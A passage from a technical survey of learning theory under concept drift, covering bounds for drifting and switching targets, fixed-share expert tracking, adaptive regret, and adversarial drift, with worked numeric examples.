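The construction also indicates that agnostic learning is this hard only when the labels are nearly random, at least in how well functions in H can predict them. Ma and colleagues' bound for labels flipped with probability at most η, which is about √(dΔ) divided by √(1 − 2η), is consistent with this. While η stays well below 1/2, the error still grows as the square root of the drift. When η is close enough to 1/2 that 1 − 2η is about (dΔ)^(1/3), the bound becomes (dΔ)^(1/3) as well. A moderate amount of this kind of noise therefore does not make the drift problem much harder for a learner with unlimited computing time.

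### When only the inputs drift

For a fixed, noise-free target with drifting inputs, Bartlett's bound of d^(2/3)Δ^(1/2) is about 0.015 in the running example. Barve and Long improved the dependence on d. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, their bound corresponds to an error of √(dΔ), or 0.01.

The proof has to show that a function with a high error now would very likely have disagreed with the target on an earlier example. Suppose a function disagrees with the target on more than ε of the current inputs. One step earlier it disagreed on more than ε − Δ of them, two steps earlier on more than ε − 2Δ, and so on. Each example from the last ε/(2Δ) steps therefore had a chance of at least ε/2 of revealing a disagreement. For ε = 0.02 and Δ = 0.00001, that is 1,000 examples with a chance of at least 0.01 each, and a given bad function agrees with the target on all of them with probability less than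 one in 20,000. Ruling out all the bad functions in H at once takes about (d/ε) log(1/ε) examples. The last ε/(2Δ) steps provide that many if Δ is at most about ε²/(d log(1/ε)).

Since the old labels are still correct, keeping old examples only rules out more wrong functions. The learner therefore needs neither a window nor the value of Δ.

The error still need not vanish, because the inputs can move to places the learner has never seen. Suppose every input so far has been the same point, and probability then starts to move from it to ten new points at a total rate of 0.00001 per step. After 1,000 steps, the new points have a total probability of 0.01. The learner has seen about five examples from them on average, so about 60% of the new points are still unseen and it has to guess their labels. Its error is about 0.003. This is the water-truck argument with moving inputs in place of a moving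 target. But once the learner has seen a point, it knows its label from then on, so the adversary needs new inputs to keep the error up.

*Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* combines the two noise-free cases in one algorithm that handles drift in both inputs and targets. The algorithm's error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, even if only one of them drifts. The paper also bounds the total number of mistakes a related algorithm makes when only the average drift over a run is limited.

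### Sources that do not stray far

In the agnostic example, a learner with a million recorded examples uses only 2,900 of them. Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023), in *Theory and Algorithm for Batch Distribution Drift Problems*, object that methods of this kind get no benefit from the older data. Under Bartlett's assumption alone, this is unavoidable in the worst case, because after 100,000 steps at this drift rate the distribution may not overlap at all with the original one. To use more of the record, a learner needs a stronger assumption or several examples from each distribution, as in the setting of Awasthi and colleagues.

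One such assumption is that the source stays close to where it was. The bound mΔ on the drift error assumes that every step takes the source further from its past, but many sources wander back and forth. Mazzetto and Upfal consider a source whose distance from its state i steps ago is at most i^α·Δ, for some α between 0 and 1. With α = 1, this allows the same distances as Bartlett's limit. With α = 1/2, which is typical of a random walk, the drift error grows only as √m·Δ. In the running example, the best window then has about 316,000 examples and the error is about 0.011, an eighth of the earlier figure.

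They also give a more extreme case, in which a share 1 − Δ of the probability never moves and the remaining Δ is redistributed at every step. The source may change by Δ each time, but it is never more than Δ away from any earlier state. With enough data, the error falls to about Δ, or 0.00001. A learner that knew only the per-step limit would still choose a window of 2,900 and could guarantee only an error of at most 0.088.

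The learner has to know the pattern of the drift to choose these windows. Mazzetto and Upfal's general rule uses a limit, for each age, on how far the source may be from its state that many steps ago. The best window is the longest one whose oldest example has a drift limit no greater than the statistical error. They prove that no method does better by more than a constant factor, provided the limits grow without sudden jumps. They later solved the problem of choosing a window without knowing the pattern of the drift.

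### Sources that move steadily in one direction

A distribution that moves far can also be easier to learn from than the general rate suggests, if it moves steadily. In *Learning under persistent drift*, Freund and Mansour (1997) study a distribution that moves at a constant rate from one extreme distribution to another. It may move quickly, as long as its direction stays the same.

For example, a shop's customers might gradually switch from ordering by phone to ordering online, with the online share rising by the same amount every day. If the distribution within each group stays the same, the overall distribution is a mixture of two fixed distributions. The error of any function is then a weighted average of its errors on the two groups. The weights change at a constant rate, so the error of every function in H changes linearly over time.

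A plain window estimates a function's error at the window's midpoint, about m/2 steps ago. Freund and Mansour instead estimate each function's current error with a simple weighting of the examples, and choose the function with the lowest estimate. One way to get such weights is to fit a straight line to a function's record of mistakes and extend it to the next step. The line's value there is a weighted count of the mistakes. The newest example has a weight of about 4/m, the weights fall steadily to zero two-thirds of the way back, and the oldest example has a weight of about −2/m.

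Because of the negative weights, old mistakes count in a function's favour. This is reasonable because a function that used to make many mistakes and now makes few is probably still improving. An ordinary learner can still be used. With two labels, counting a mistake negatively has the same effect as flipping the example's label and counting it positively, so the learner can flip the labels in the oldest third of the window and minimize weighted disagreements as usual.

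Extrapolating in this way removes the drift error but doubles the noise, to about 2√(d/m). In the running example, a window of 2,900 would give an error of 0.117, worse than the plain method's 0.088. Extrapolation does better only if the movement has been steady for more than about 5,200 steps. At this rate, the source takes 100,000 steps to move between two distributions with nothing in common, and by then the error is only 0.02. In general, 1/Δ steps of steady movement bring the error down to about 2√(dΔ), so the error with noisy labels no longer has to scale as the cube root of dΔ.

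The comparison is similar for rapid drift. At Δ = 0.001, the plain window gives an error of about 0.41, hardly better than guessing, while extrapolating over all 1,000 steps of the drift gives 0.2.

None of this contradicts the lower bound. The biased coins also move steadily in one direction, but they have been moving for only 2,900 steps when the learner has to predict, too few for extrapolation to help.

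With regression weights, the learner does not need to know how fast the source moves or either of the extreme distributions, because the line's slope is estimated from the data. It must know that the movement is a steady mixture of two distributions, and for how long this has been true. If the source moved at 0.00001 per step for the first two-thirds of a 100,000-step window and then stopped, the fitted line would still slope, and its estimate of a function's current error could be off by about 0.15. The plain window of 2,900 examples would have no drift error by then.

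## Changes that are arbitrary but rare

*Learning Changing Concepts by Exploiting the Structure of Change* (Bartlett, Ben-David and Kulkarni, 1996; journal version 2000) limits how often the target changes but allows each change to be of any size. For example, a machine on an assembly line may hold its alignment for weeks, then lose it in a second when a bolt breaks. A small limit on the change at each step can't describe such a source, because a single step may change the label of every input.

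### The model and the task

The inputs come independently from a fixed distribution D, which the learner doesn't know. The targets f₁, …, f_n all belong to a class H of VC dimension d, and the labels are noise-free. The target may change from any function in H to any other, but it does so on at most a fraction Δ of the steps. For example, Δ = 0.0001 allows 100 changes in a million examples.

The learner's first task is to estimate the past. Given all n examples, it returns a sequence of functions h₁, …, h_n. Its error at step t is the probability that h_t and f_t disagree on a fresh input from D.

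The method returns any sequence of functions from H that fits every label and switches at most Δn times. Such a sequence exists because the true targets form one. A learner with a solver for the consistency problem can find one greedily by extending each stretch of examples for as long as a single function fits them all, then starting a new stretch. The result has the fewest switches of any sequence that fits the labels.

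### Counting the sequences

The proof that any such sequence is accurate treats each sequence as a single function and counts the labellings of the record that the permitted sequences can produce.

1. There are at most (e/Δ)^(Δn) ways to place the switches, which is about e^1,021.
2. The switches cut the record into at most 101 stretches. The count is largest when they are equally long, at about 9,900 examples each. On a stretch of L examples, H can produce at most (eL/d)^d labellings, here about e^79. For all the stretches together, that makes about e^7,980.
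3. The permitted sequences can therefore produce at most about e^9,000 labellings, a tiny part of the e^693,000 that a million yes/no labels allow.
4. A sequence with average error ε fits all n labels with probability at most e^(−εn). For ε above 0.009, this is less than e^(−9,000), which is small enough to outweigh the number of labellings.

Step 4 is slightly incomplete, because the possible labellings depend on which inputs come up. The standard correction is to imagine an extra, unseen input at every step. A bad sequence that fits the real record would very probably be wrong on at least εn/2 of the extra inputs. But the real and extra inputs at each step come from the same distribution, so either was equally likely to be the real one. Having all the errors land on the extra inputs is therefore at least as unlikely as getting heads εn/2 times in a row. This correction raises the threshold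 in the example from 0.009 to about 0.028.

The logarithm of the count is about Δd log(1/Δ) per example. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that if ε exceeds a constant times Δd log(1/Δ), then with high probability every permitted sequence that fits a long enough record is accurate to within ε. The proof swaps inputs only within a step, so it would also work if D changed between steps, provided the inputs stayed independent.

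The logarithm partly reflects real error, because a sequence can switch to a wrong function during a chance run of inputs that the function labels correctly. Suppose the target is "always 0" for all million steps, and H also contains a function that labels the right half of the inputs 1. The record will have about 490 runs of ten or more left-half inputs in a row. A sequence can switch to the wrong function at the start of each run and back at the end, and still fit every label. This takes about 980 switches, which a frequency of 0.001 allows, and gives an average error of about 0.0027. The greedy learner would make no switches here.

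No learner can achieve error below order dΔ on every class. Suppose nine inputs each have probability Δ, a tenth input has the remaining probability, and the adversary assigns new random labels to the nine every 1/Δ steps. Each of the nine has about a 1/e chance of not appearing between one change and the next, in which case the learner has to guess its label. The learner's average error is therefore at least about 9Δ/(2e), or 0.00017 for Δ = 0.0001, even if it knows when the labels change.

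### Two rates with the same symbol

Ignoring the logarithm, the tolerable Δ is thus about ε/d, compared with about ε²/d for a slowly moving target. Halving the error requires the target to switch half as often, whereas a drifting target would have to move a quarter as fast.

The difference is that examples stay valid between switches, whereas with a drifting target they go out of date while the learner is still collecting them. With rare switches, it is therefore enough for each stretch between them to contain about d/ε examples, as many as a fixed target would need.

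The two rates measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that rare switches are the milder assumption. For slow drift, Δ = 0.0001 means that up to one input in 10,000 changes its label at every step. As a switch frequency, it means that the target changes once every 10,000 steps on average, but each change can affect any number of labels. A target that drifts by a tiny amount at every step has a switch frequency of 1, so the result for rare switches guarantees nothing for it. The guarantees also differ, because Helmbold and Long's bound holds at every step after the start-up period, while the bound here holds only for an average.

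### Turning slow drift into rare switches

Bartlett and colleagues connect the two models by approximating a slowly moving target with one that rarely changes. The drift has to be small only on average. A single step may be large, as long as the probabilities that consecutive targets disagree add up to at most Δn over the whole run.

The approximation starts as a copy of the first target. It stays fixed until the target's movements since the last copy add up to more than ε/24, and is then replaced by a copy of the current target. It therefore never disagrees with the current target on more than a fraction ε/24 of the inputs. Since the target's total movement is at most Δn, the approximation changes at most 24Δn/ε times, which is a switch frequency of 24Δ/ε.

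The learner then looks for a sequence with this switch frequency that disagrees with as few labels as possible. The copies disagree with only about εn/24 labels on average. The rest of the argument is the one Helmbold and Long used for a window, with whole sequences in place of single functions.

Replacing the switch frequency with 24Δ/ε turns the condition on ε into roughly ε² > constant × Δd log(1/ε). The tolerable drift is again about ε²/(d log(1/ε)), as in Helmbold and Long's theorem. One factor of ε comes from the requirement for rare switches, and the other appears because a more accurate approximation requires more frequent copies.

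For example, suppose the target drifts by one in a million per step, and ignore the factor of 24. If the copies may be off by 0.01, they need to change at most once in 10,000 steps. This is the earlier switch frequency of 0.0001, for which the simple count gave an error of about 0.009 with d = 10, so both parts of the error are about 0.01.

An algorithm that skips the approximation and returns any slowly changing sequence that fits the labels can have large error. For example, let D be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let H contain the function "always 1" and all the singletons, which are functions that label exactly one input 1 and everything else 0. This class has VC dimension 2. Suppose the target is "always 1" throughout, and at each step t let h_t be the singleton that labels only the input x_t as 1. This sequence fits every label and changes very little, since two singletons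 differ on only two points, which have probability zero. But each h_t is wrong on every input except one, so its error is 1 at every step.

In the counting argument, singletons that change at every step can produce all 2^n labellings of the record without any measurable movement, so fitting the record is no evidence of accuracy. A limit on the number of switches rules out this sequence.

### Slow walks on a graph

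The count also shrinks if the learner knows something about which functions the target can change to next. Bartlett and colleagues represent this knowledge as a graph whose nodes are functions, with an edge from each function to those that may follow it. The target mostly stays at the same node and occasionally moves to a neighbour.

For example, a shop might want to predict whether a product will sell out on a given day, using one rule for each season. The four rules form a cycle, because spring can only be followed by summer, but the dates of the changes vary from year to year. The starting season and the dates of the changes therefore determine a permitted sequence.

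Ten years of daily records contain 3,650 examples and up to 40 moves. There are at most about e^222 permitted sequences, counting the four possible starting seasons. With 99% confidence, any permitted sequence that fits the whole record has an average error of at most about 0.062. This bound needs no imaginary inputs and has no hidden constants, because the number of sequences is finite. For an arbitrary class with d = 10 and the same switch frequency, Δd log(1/Δ) is about 0.5, which is too large to be useful.

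The VC dimension does not appear in this calculation, so each of the four rules can be arbitrarily complicated. If every function had r possible successors instead of one, the bound would grow by only Δ log r. This structure limits which change may come next, whereas Blum and Chalasani (1992), in *Learning Switching Concepts*, rely on the target repeatedly returning to a small number of functions.

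### From estimating the past to predicting the next label

A sequence of functions can estimate past labels very well on average and still be useless for predicting the next one. Suppose the sequence is allowed one more switch, and it comes just before the newest example. The last function then has to fit only that example and may be wrong almost everywhere else. In a record of a million examples, the switch adds at most one millionth to the average error. But a learner that always predicted with the last function of such a sequence could be wrong nearly all the time.

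Even for a sensible learner, the newest function is the hardest to estimate, because there are no later examples and, shortly after a switch, only a few of the earlier ones are valid.

Thresholds on a line show the difference between learning in hindsight and predicting step by step. If inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the threshold is redrawn at random every 10,000 steps, a learner that looks back over a complete stretch can place the threshold so accurately that it makes about half a mistake on average over the 10,000 steps. Not knowing exactly when the switch happened adds less than one more mistake on average. A learner that predicts as it goes makes most of its mistakes early in the stretch, when the threshold could still be in a wide gap between examples. Aberlé, Quinn and Saday (2026) calculate in *Look buddy, it's transient, shifting like water* that every learner makes at least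 ½ ln((k + 2)/2) mistakes on average over k steps, which is about 4.3 here. The logarithm therefore can't be removed for this class in prediction.

Bartlett and colleagues turn estimation into prediction by requiring the estimated sequence to end in a constant tail, a stretch in which the function does not change. The last function then has to fit the whole tail, so the learner can no longer use a spare switch to fit only the newest example.

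With a tail of fixed length m, the learner may predict badly after each real switch until it has seen m examples of the new target. This can affect up to a share mΔ of all steps. On the other steps, the last function has fitted m valid labels and has an error of about d/m. The average error is lowest, at about 2√(dΔ), when the tail is √(d/Δ) examples long. For d = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, the tail is 316 examples long and the error is 0.063, compared with 0.009 for estimation. A fixed tail thus loses the whole advantage over slow drift, since the tolerable switch frequency falls from about ε/d to about ε²/d.

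When the target already drifts slowly, rare jumps need not raise the order of the average loss. Crammer and colleagues show this for a class of N functions whose target moves by at most λ in probability on most steps but occasionally makes a large shift. Their learner restarts every √(ln N/λ) steps, so a large shift ruins at most the block in which it falls. If large shifts make up at most a share λ of the steps, they add at most about √(λ ln N) to the average loss, which is the same order as the loss from slow drift alone.

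If the target stays fixed between changes, a learner can do better by varying how many recent examples it uses. It can work backwards from the newest example and choose a function that fits the longest possible run. At k steps after a change, this run includes at least the k examples seen since the change, so the error is about d/k, up to a logarithmic factor. Over 10,000 steps after a change with d = 10, that adds up to about 79 mistakes, an average error of 0.008. The learner is still unreliable just after a change, but now only for a few dozen steps.

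Aberlé and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for n stretches in T steps, even if the learner doesn't know when the switches happen. Their method starts a new copy of the one-inclusion graph learner at every step and takes a vote that gives more weight to copies that have recently predicted well. It makes at most on the order of nd log T mistakes. If T is at least nd, the adversary can force at least about 0.3nd mistakes by choosing new random labels for d inputs at each switch. The learner has to guess each label the first time it comes up, so in a long stretch it gets half of the d labels wrong on average, or five when d = 10.

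Hanneke and colleagues bound the error at each step for any mixture of drift and jumps. If the last change was a jump k steps ago, their bound is of order d log(k/d)/k, the same decay as for a fixed target. They also show that the average error goes to zero if the sum of the drift rates grows more slowly than the number of steps. Each jump adds at most 1 to this sum, so it is enough for jumps to become ever rarer. For lines through the origin and inputs uniform on a circle, the condition on the sum is also necessary.

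### Switches hidden by noise

Without label noise, the learner can detect a switch as soon as no single function fits the recent labels. With noisy labels, it can't be sure whether the target has changed or it has just seen a few unlucky examples. The counting argument still works for estimation if the learner chooses the function with the fewest mistakes instead of requiring a perfect fit. As with a fixed source, the excess error is then roughly the square root of the noise-free rate, √(Δd log(1/Δ)).

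Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*, study a simpler prediction problem. The learner sees a series of noisy numbers and tries to track their mean, which jumps S times in T steps. Its score is the total squared distance between its predictions and the true mean.

If the jump times were known, the learner would average the numbers observed since the last jump. After k observations with variance σ², this average has a squared error of σ²/k, so the total squared error between two jumps is about σ² times the logarithm of the number of steps between them. When the times are unknown, the delay in detecting jumps adds a similar amount. Detecting a jump of size g takes roughly σ² log T/g² observations, and each step of delay adds about g² to the total squared error. The delay adds about σ² log T per jump, whatever the jump's size, because smaller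 jumps take longer to detect but add less error at each step.

Gafni and colleagues need no minimum size for the jumps and no minimum time between them, although earlier work on detecting changes usually assumed both. Their algorithm predicts the average of all observations since its last restart. At each step it checks every split of those observations into an earlier and a later part, and it restarts if the two averages in any split differ by more than chance would explain. Its total error is at most of order σ²(S + 1) log T, and no algorithm can guarantee less than order σ²(S + 1) log(T/(S + 1)).

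The main difficulty in their analysis is that a missed jump makes the next one harder to detect. Suppose the mean rises from 0 to 0.5, the learner misses this, and the mean stays at 0.5 for as long as it was at 0 before falling back. The learner's average is then 0.25, so the fall looks half as large as it is, and detecting it takes about four times as many observations. Gafni and colleagues show that this effect stays limited if the algorithm reacts only to jumps that are large compared with the uncertainty of its current average.

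### When the inputs jump and the target stays

Aberlé and colleagues mainly study the reverse case, in which a fixed target labels every example and the input distribution changes abruptly. The run has at most n stretches. At the start of each stretch, the adversary picks a new distribution based on everything so far, and the inputs in that stretch are drawn independently from it.

What the learner knows remains true after a jump, but the adversary can make it irrelevant. For thresholds, the learner knows after the first stretch that the threshold lies in some small gap between two examples. The adversary can then move all the inputs into that gap, where the learner has no information about the threshold's position. The learner therefore makes the same ½ ln((k + 2)/2) mistakes in every stretch of k steps as it would for a new threshold.

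For other classes, what the learner has already seen limits its later mistakes. If H contains all possible labellings of d points, the learner needs to see each point only once, so the jumps can cause at most d mistakes in total. To cover the cases in between, Aberlé and colleagues define the epoch dimension as the largest number of yes/no questions an adversary can ask in n rounds such that every combination of answers fits some function in H. The adversary must choose all the questions in a round together, but can base them on the answers from earlier rounds. With one round, the epoch dimension is the VC dimension.

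The best possible number of mistakes is between about 0.3 times the epoch dimension (for runs at least that long) and 12(1 + ln T) times it. The upper bound holds even for a learner that doesn't know n or when the jumps occur. If the target may also change at every jump, n times the VC dimension replaces the epoch dimension.

| Class | Inputs jump, target fixed | Target may jump too |
|---|---|---|
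| Thresholds on a line | n | n |
| Half-spaces in d dimensions | dn + 1 | (d + 1)n |
| All labellings of d points | d | dn |

For half-spaces in ten dimensions and 100 stretches, the value is 1,001 for a fixed target and 1,100 for a changing one, so a fixed target is hardly any easier to learn. For all labellings of ten points, the values are 10 and 1,000, so a fixed target is much easier.

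## A fixed number of changes when inputs are chosen adversarially

The guarantees for classification so far have relied on random inputs. In online learning theory, an adversary often chooses every input and label, and may do so in response to the learner's past predictions. There is then no distribution to define an error rate, so the learner is evaluated by its regret against the best sequence of functions, chosen in hindsight, that changes at most K times in T rounds. Each change may be of any size, as in the setting with rare switches and random inputs.

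The simplest version has N experts, which may be people, algorithms or the functions in a finite class. In each round, the learner spreads a total weight of 1 over the experts and then sees each expert's loss, a number between 0 and 1. The learner's loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses. For yes/no labels, this is the probability of a mistake if the learner follows one expert chosen at random according to the weights.

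### Exponential weights

The standard method for a fixed comparator is exponential weights. All experts start with equal weight. After each round, the learner multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The learning rate η determines how strongly the learner reacts to a loss. The proof that the method works tracks what the total weight would be without rescaling.

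1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the learner's loss in a round is at most 1/η times the logarithm of the factor by which the total weight shrinks, plus η/8.
2. Over T rounds, the learner's total loss is therefore at most (1/η) ln(1/W) + ηT/8, where W is the total weight at the end.
3. W is at least the final weight of any single expert. An expert that starts with weight p and has total loss L ends with weight pe^(−ηL).
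4. The learner's total loss therefore exceeds L by at most (1/η) ln(1/p) + ηT/8.

With p = 1/N and the best choice of η, the regret is at most √(T ln N/2). For 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 152, or 0.015 per round.

This method adapts slowly to change. If one expert has made 500 fewer mistakes than another and the second then becomes the better one, their weights are equal only once the first has made 500 more mistakes than the second from then on. Hazan and Seshadhri (2009), in *Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments*, give an example with squared error in which a learner has low regret despite adapting slowly. The correct answer is 1 for the first half of the run and −1 for the second half, and the learner always predicts the average of the past answers. Its total error is about T, the same as always predicting 0, the best fixed number. But almost all of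 this error comes from the second half, where always predicting −1 would have given no error.

### The fixed-share update

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, add one step to exponential weights. Each round of their fixed-share algorithm goes as follows:

1. The learner predicts with the current weights.
2. It multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss) and rescales, as before.
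3. Each expert gives up a share α of its weight, which the learner divides equally among the other experts.

The third step keeps every weight at or above α/(N − 1), so an expert that has done badly for a long time can still recover quickly.

The regret depends on how many sequences of experts the learner competes with. There are T − 1 places for K switches, N choices for the first expert, and N − 1 choices at each switch. With 100 experts, 10,000 rounds and nine switches, there are about e^70 ways to place the switches and e^46 ways to choose the experts, or e^116 sequences in all. If the learner ran exponential weights with each sequence as an expert, its regret would be at most √(T × 116/2), or about 762, but it could never store that many weights.

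Fixed share does almost as well with only 100 weights. Imagine generating a sequence at random by starting with a random expert and switching to a random other expert with probability α before each later round. A particular sequence with K switches then has probability

p = (1/N) × (α/(N − 1))^K × (1 − α)^(T−1−K).

The learner can use these probabilities as the starting weights for exponential weights over all sequences. Sequences that are currently at the same expert have the same loss in this round and the same chances of switching later, so the learner can add up their weights and store only the sum. These N sums are exactly the fixed-share weights. Step 4 of the earlier proof then bounds the regret by (1/η) ln(1/p) + ηT/8, where

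ln(1/p) = ln N + K ln(N − 1) + K ln(1/α) + (T − 1 − K) ln(1/(1 − α)).

The best α is the actual switch frequency K/(T − 1), which is 0.0009 in the example. With this α, ln(1/p) is 118, the best η is 0.31, and the regret is at most 768, or 0.077 per round. This bound is about five times the bound for a single fixed expert.

Each switch adds about 38 to this bound, which is roughly the number of rounds a new best expert needs to go from the minimum weight to the largest if it is always right and the others are always wrong. The nine switches account for 340 of the 768, and the term ηT/8 accounts for another 384. The rest comes from finding the first expert and from the weight that moves to other experts between switches. Given the switch times, a learner could restart exponential weights at each switch and have a regret of at most 480.

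For some losses, such as squared error and the logarithmic loss used to score probability forecasts, the learner can combine the experts' predictions in a way that avoids the ηT/8 term. The regret for logarithmic loss in the example is then at most 118. Herbster and Warmuth's original bound is for such losses and is of order K log N + K log(T/K). *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) still gives essentially these two guarantees for fixed share, one growing with √T for general bounded losses and one growing only logarithmically with T. Herbster and Warmuth also give a bound for losses of at most 1 per round, in which the total loss of the best sequence replaces T. If that loss stays small, the regret does not grow with the length of the run.

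### The price of assuming nothing about the inputs

The bound is useful only when K is small relative to T. If the best expert changes every 100 rounds instead of every 1,000, the bound in the example rises from 0.077 to 0.225 per round. If it changes every ten rounds, the bound is 0.63, which is useless for yes/no labels because random guessing has an expected loss of 1/2.

The bound also depends on ln N, so it gives no guarantee for infinite classes. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning when inputs are random, but not when an adversary chooses them, even if the target never changes. For example, the class of thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1 has VC dimension 1. The adversary presents the input 0.5 and labels it by a coin flip, then does the same with the midpoint of the interval where the threshold could still be, and so on. After 20 rounds this interval is about a millionth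 wide, but some thresholds still fit every label. The adversary can continue forever, and the learner is wrong half the time on average.

The Littlestone dimension is the relevant measure in this setting. It is the epoch dimension of Aberlé and colleagues without a limit on the number of rounds, so the adversary can choose each question after seeing all the previous answers. According to *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021), the best possible regret against a fixed function is of order √(dT), where d here is the Littlestone dimension.

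*Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) calls classes with finite Littlestone dimension "somewhat contrived", since even thresholds on an interval don't qualify. But if inputs can take only a million values, thresholds have Littlestone dimension 19, and a learner that predicts with the majority of the thresholds consistent with past labels makes at most 19 mistakes.

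Limiting the adversary can also make learning possible. Blanchard and Kpotufe let it choose a distribution for each input from some permitted set, possibly a different one every round. When the adversary fixes its choices in advance and the class has finite VC dimension, they prove that learning is possible exactly when the length of a modified midpoint game is limited for every ε above zero. In this version, each question must be a region where two functions disagree, and some permitted distribution must give that region probability at least ε. For linear classifiers, they show that one algorithm works for every permitted set that allows learning, without being given the set. *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (2026) studies which permitted sets make every class of finite VC dimension learnable.

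### Low regret on every interval

Shifting regret still measures performance only over the whole run. Hazan and Seshadhri's adaptive regret is the largest regret over any stretch of consecutive rounds, measured against the best fixed choice for that stretch. The learner that predicted the average of past answers has adaptive regret of order T, because its regret over the second half alone is of that order.

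If the adaptive regret is at most R, the regret against a sequence with K switches is at most (K + 1)R, since each of the K + 1 stretches adds at most R. Low shifting regret doesn't guarantee low adaptive regret, because a learner can do better than the comparator on some stretches and so offset a bad stretch elsewhere. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (2026) points out that, when regret is added up over stretches, the learner incurs the full regret of learning on each one, which is wasteful if it could reuse an expert from an earlier stretch.

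Like the method of Aberlé and colleagues, Hazan and Seshadhri's algorithm starts a new copy of an ordinary learner in every round and favours copies that have predicted well. For any stretch of rounds, the copy started in the first round has learned only from data in that stretch. To save computing time, the algorithm discards most copies soon and keeps a few longer. The copy from round 97 lasts five rounds and the one from round 96 lasts 129, because 96 is divisible by a higher power of two. Only about log T copies are active at once. For losses such as those in investing, the adaptive regret is of order log² T, and keeping every copy would reduce it to order log T.

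In tests on 1,000 days of trading data, using random portfolios of 5 to 25 S&P 500 stocks, the adaptive version of the investment algorithm earned one to two percentage points more per year than the ordinary version.

Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) prove in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* that restarting copies is the same as fixed share with a value of α that falls as 1/t, if the copies run exponential weights and the learner never discards any. They also calculate fixed share's exact worst-case regret on any interval for a version of logarithmic loss. In the example with nine evenly spaced switches, this regret is 5.5 for the first stretch and 12.5 for each of the other nine, which add up to the 118 found above. Finally, they show that fixed share is optimal for adaptive regret, meaning that for any algorithm, some version of fixed share has worst-case regrets that are no higher.

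### A target that moves in every round

A bound on the number of switches doesn't help if the target moves a little in every round. With adversarial inputs, such a target can force an average loss of 1/2, as in the earlier example of the slowly shifting plane. The same happens when a threshold moves one millionth left or right at random in each round and the adversary places each input exactly where the threshold was before the move. After 10,000 rounds, the threshold is typically only about 0.0001 from where it started, but the learner has been wrong half the time. Using the true threshold in each round would have given no mistakes.

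Crammer and colleagues mention an earlier solution by Cavallanti, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile, which measures the comparator's performance by its hinge loss. This loss penalizes a plane for inputs that lie close to it, even on the correct side, so the adversary's inputs also raise the comparator's loss. Crammer and colleagues instead keep counting mistakes and limit which inputs the adversary can choose.

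The model starts with a relation called "near" between functions. For example, two thresholds may be near if they are at most γ apart, or two planes if the angle between them is at most γ. The target normally moves to a function near the current one, but it can make up to K large shifts to any function in the class. In each round, the adversary picks a distribution, and the input is drawn at random from it. The distribution must be λ-good, meaning that any two near functions disagree on an input drawn from it with probability at most λ.

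This λ takes the place of the drift rate Δ. It limits how much probability the adversary can put on a region where two near functions disagree. Unlike Δ, it allows the distributions in two consecutive rounds to have no inputs in common. The adversary can also choose each distribution in response to everything that has happened so far.

Defining "near" involves a trade-off. If no two functions are near, every distribution is λ-good, but every move of the target counts as a large shift. If "always 0" and "always 1" are near, no distribution is λ-good for any λ below 1.

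### Restarting at regular intervals

For a finite class of N functions, Crammer and colleagues divide the run into blocks of m rounds and restart exponential weights at the beginning of each block. In the proof, they compare the learner with the first target in each block.

1. Suppose the block has no large shift. In its t-th round, the target has made t − 1 small moves since the block began. The current distribution is λ-good, so each of these moves changes the label of the current input with probability at most λ. The first target therefore disagrees with the current one with probability at most (t − 1)λ.
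2. Over the whole block, using the first target throughout adds at most m²λ/2 to the expected loss.
3. The learner's regret against the first target is of order √(m ln N).
4. A large shift ruins at most the block in which it occurs, which adds at most m.

Step 1 compares all the targets under the current distribution, so it doesn't matter how different the earlier distributions were. Ignoring constants, the average regret is at most √(ln N/m) + mλ/2 + Km/T. The best block length m is about (ln N)^(1/3)/λ^(2/3), which gives an average regret of order (λ ln N)^(1/3) as long as K is at most λT.

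For N = 1,000 and λ = 0.00001, the blocks are about 4,100 rounds long. The three terms are 0.041 for learning, 0.021 for drift, and at most 0.041 for up to ten large shifts per million rounds.

This bound also covers noisy labels. In the realizable case, the first target in a block makes few mistakes there. If the best function makes L\* mistakes, a suitable version of exponential weights has regret of order √(L\* ln N) + ln N. This leads to restarting every √(ln N/λ) rounds, as mentioned earlier, with an average loss of order √(λ ln N). In the example, the blocks are 831 rounds long, the first target makes at most about 3.5 mistakes per block on average, and √(λ ln N) is 0.008.

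These are the same exponents as for bounded drift, with ln N in place of the VC dimension. The inputs are much less restricted here, but the guarantee covers only the average over the run. The learner must know λ to choose the block length, but it doesn't need to know K or when the large shifts happen. It must also keep a weight for every function. Crammer and colleagues say that the results extend to infinite classes of finite VC dimension, but only for some definitions of "near".

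### An efficient algorithm for thresholds

For thresholds on a line, the learner only needs to track an interval that contains every possible position of the target, assuming no recent large shift. It predicts the label given by most thresholds in the interval. If the input falls inside the interval, the true label rules out part of the interval, and at least half of it if the prediction was wrong. The learner then extends the interval by γ on each side, because the target may have moved. If all the thresholds in the interval agree on a label and that label is wrong, a large shift must have happened, and the learner starts again from the full range.

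The interval settles at a width where growth and shrinkage balance. A λ-good distribution puts probability at most λ on any stretch of length γ, so an interval of width w contains the next input with probability at most about wλ/γ. If the learner made a mistake every time an input landed in the interval, the interval would shrink by about w/2 × wλ/γ per round on average. It grows by 2γ per round, so the width would settle near 2γ/√λ, and the error would be about 2√λ. Crammer and colleagues prove an average error of at most √(5λ), plus terms for large shifts and start-up that vanish as the run gets longer. For λ = 0.0001, √(5λ) is 0.022.

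They also prove that no learner can have an average error below about 0.16√λ. In each period of 2/√λ rounds, their adversary flips a coin to decide whether the threshold stays still or moves steadily to the right and then back. Each time, the learner has to guess the first label that would reveal the movement. This is similar to the water trucks, except that the threshold returns to its starting point, so the adversary can repeat the process forever.

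### Drifting planes and the Perceptron

Crammer and colleagues analyse the Modified Perceptron for planes through the origin. The algorithm represents a plane by a unit vector w perpendicular to it. After a mistake on a unit vector input x, it replaces w with w − 2(w·x)x, which also has length 1.

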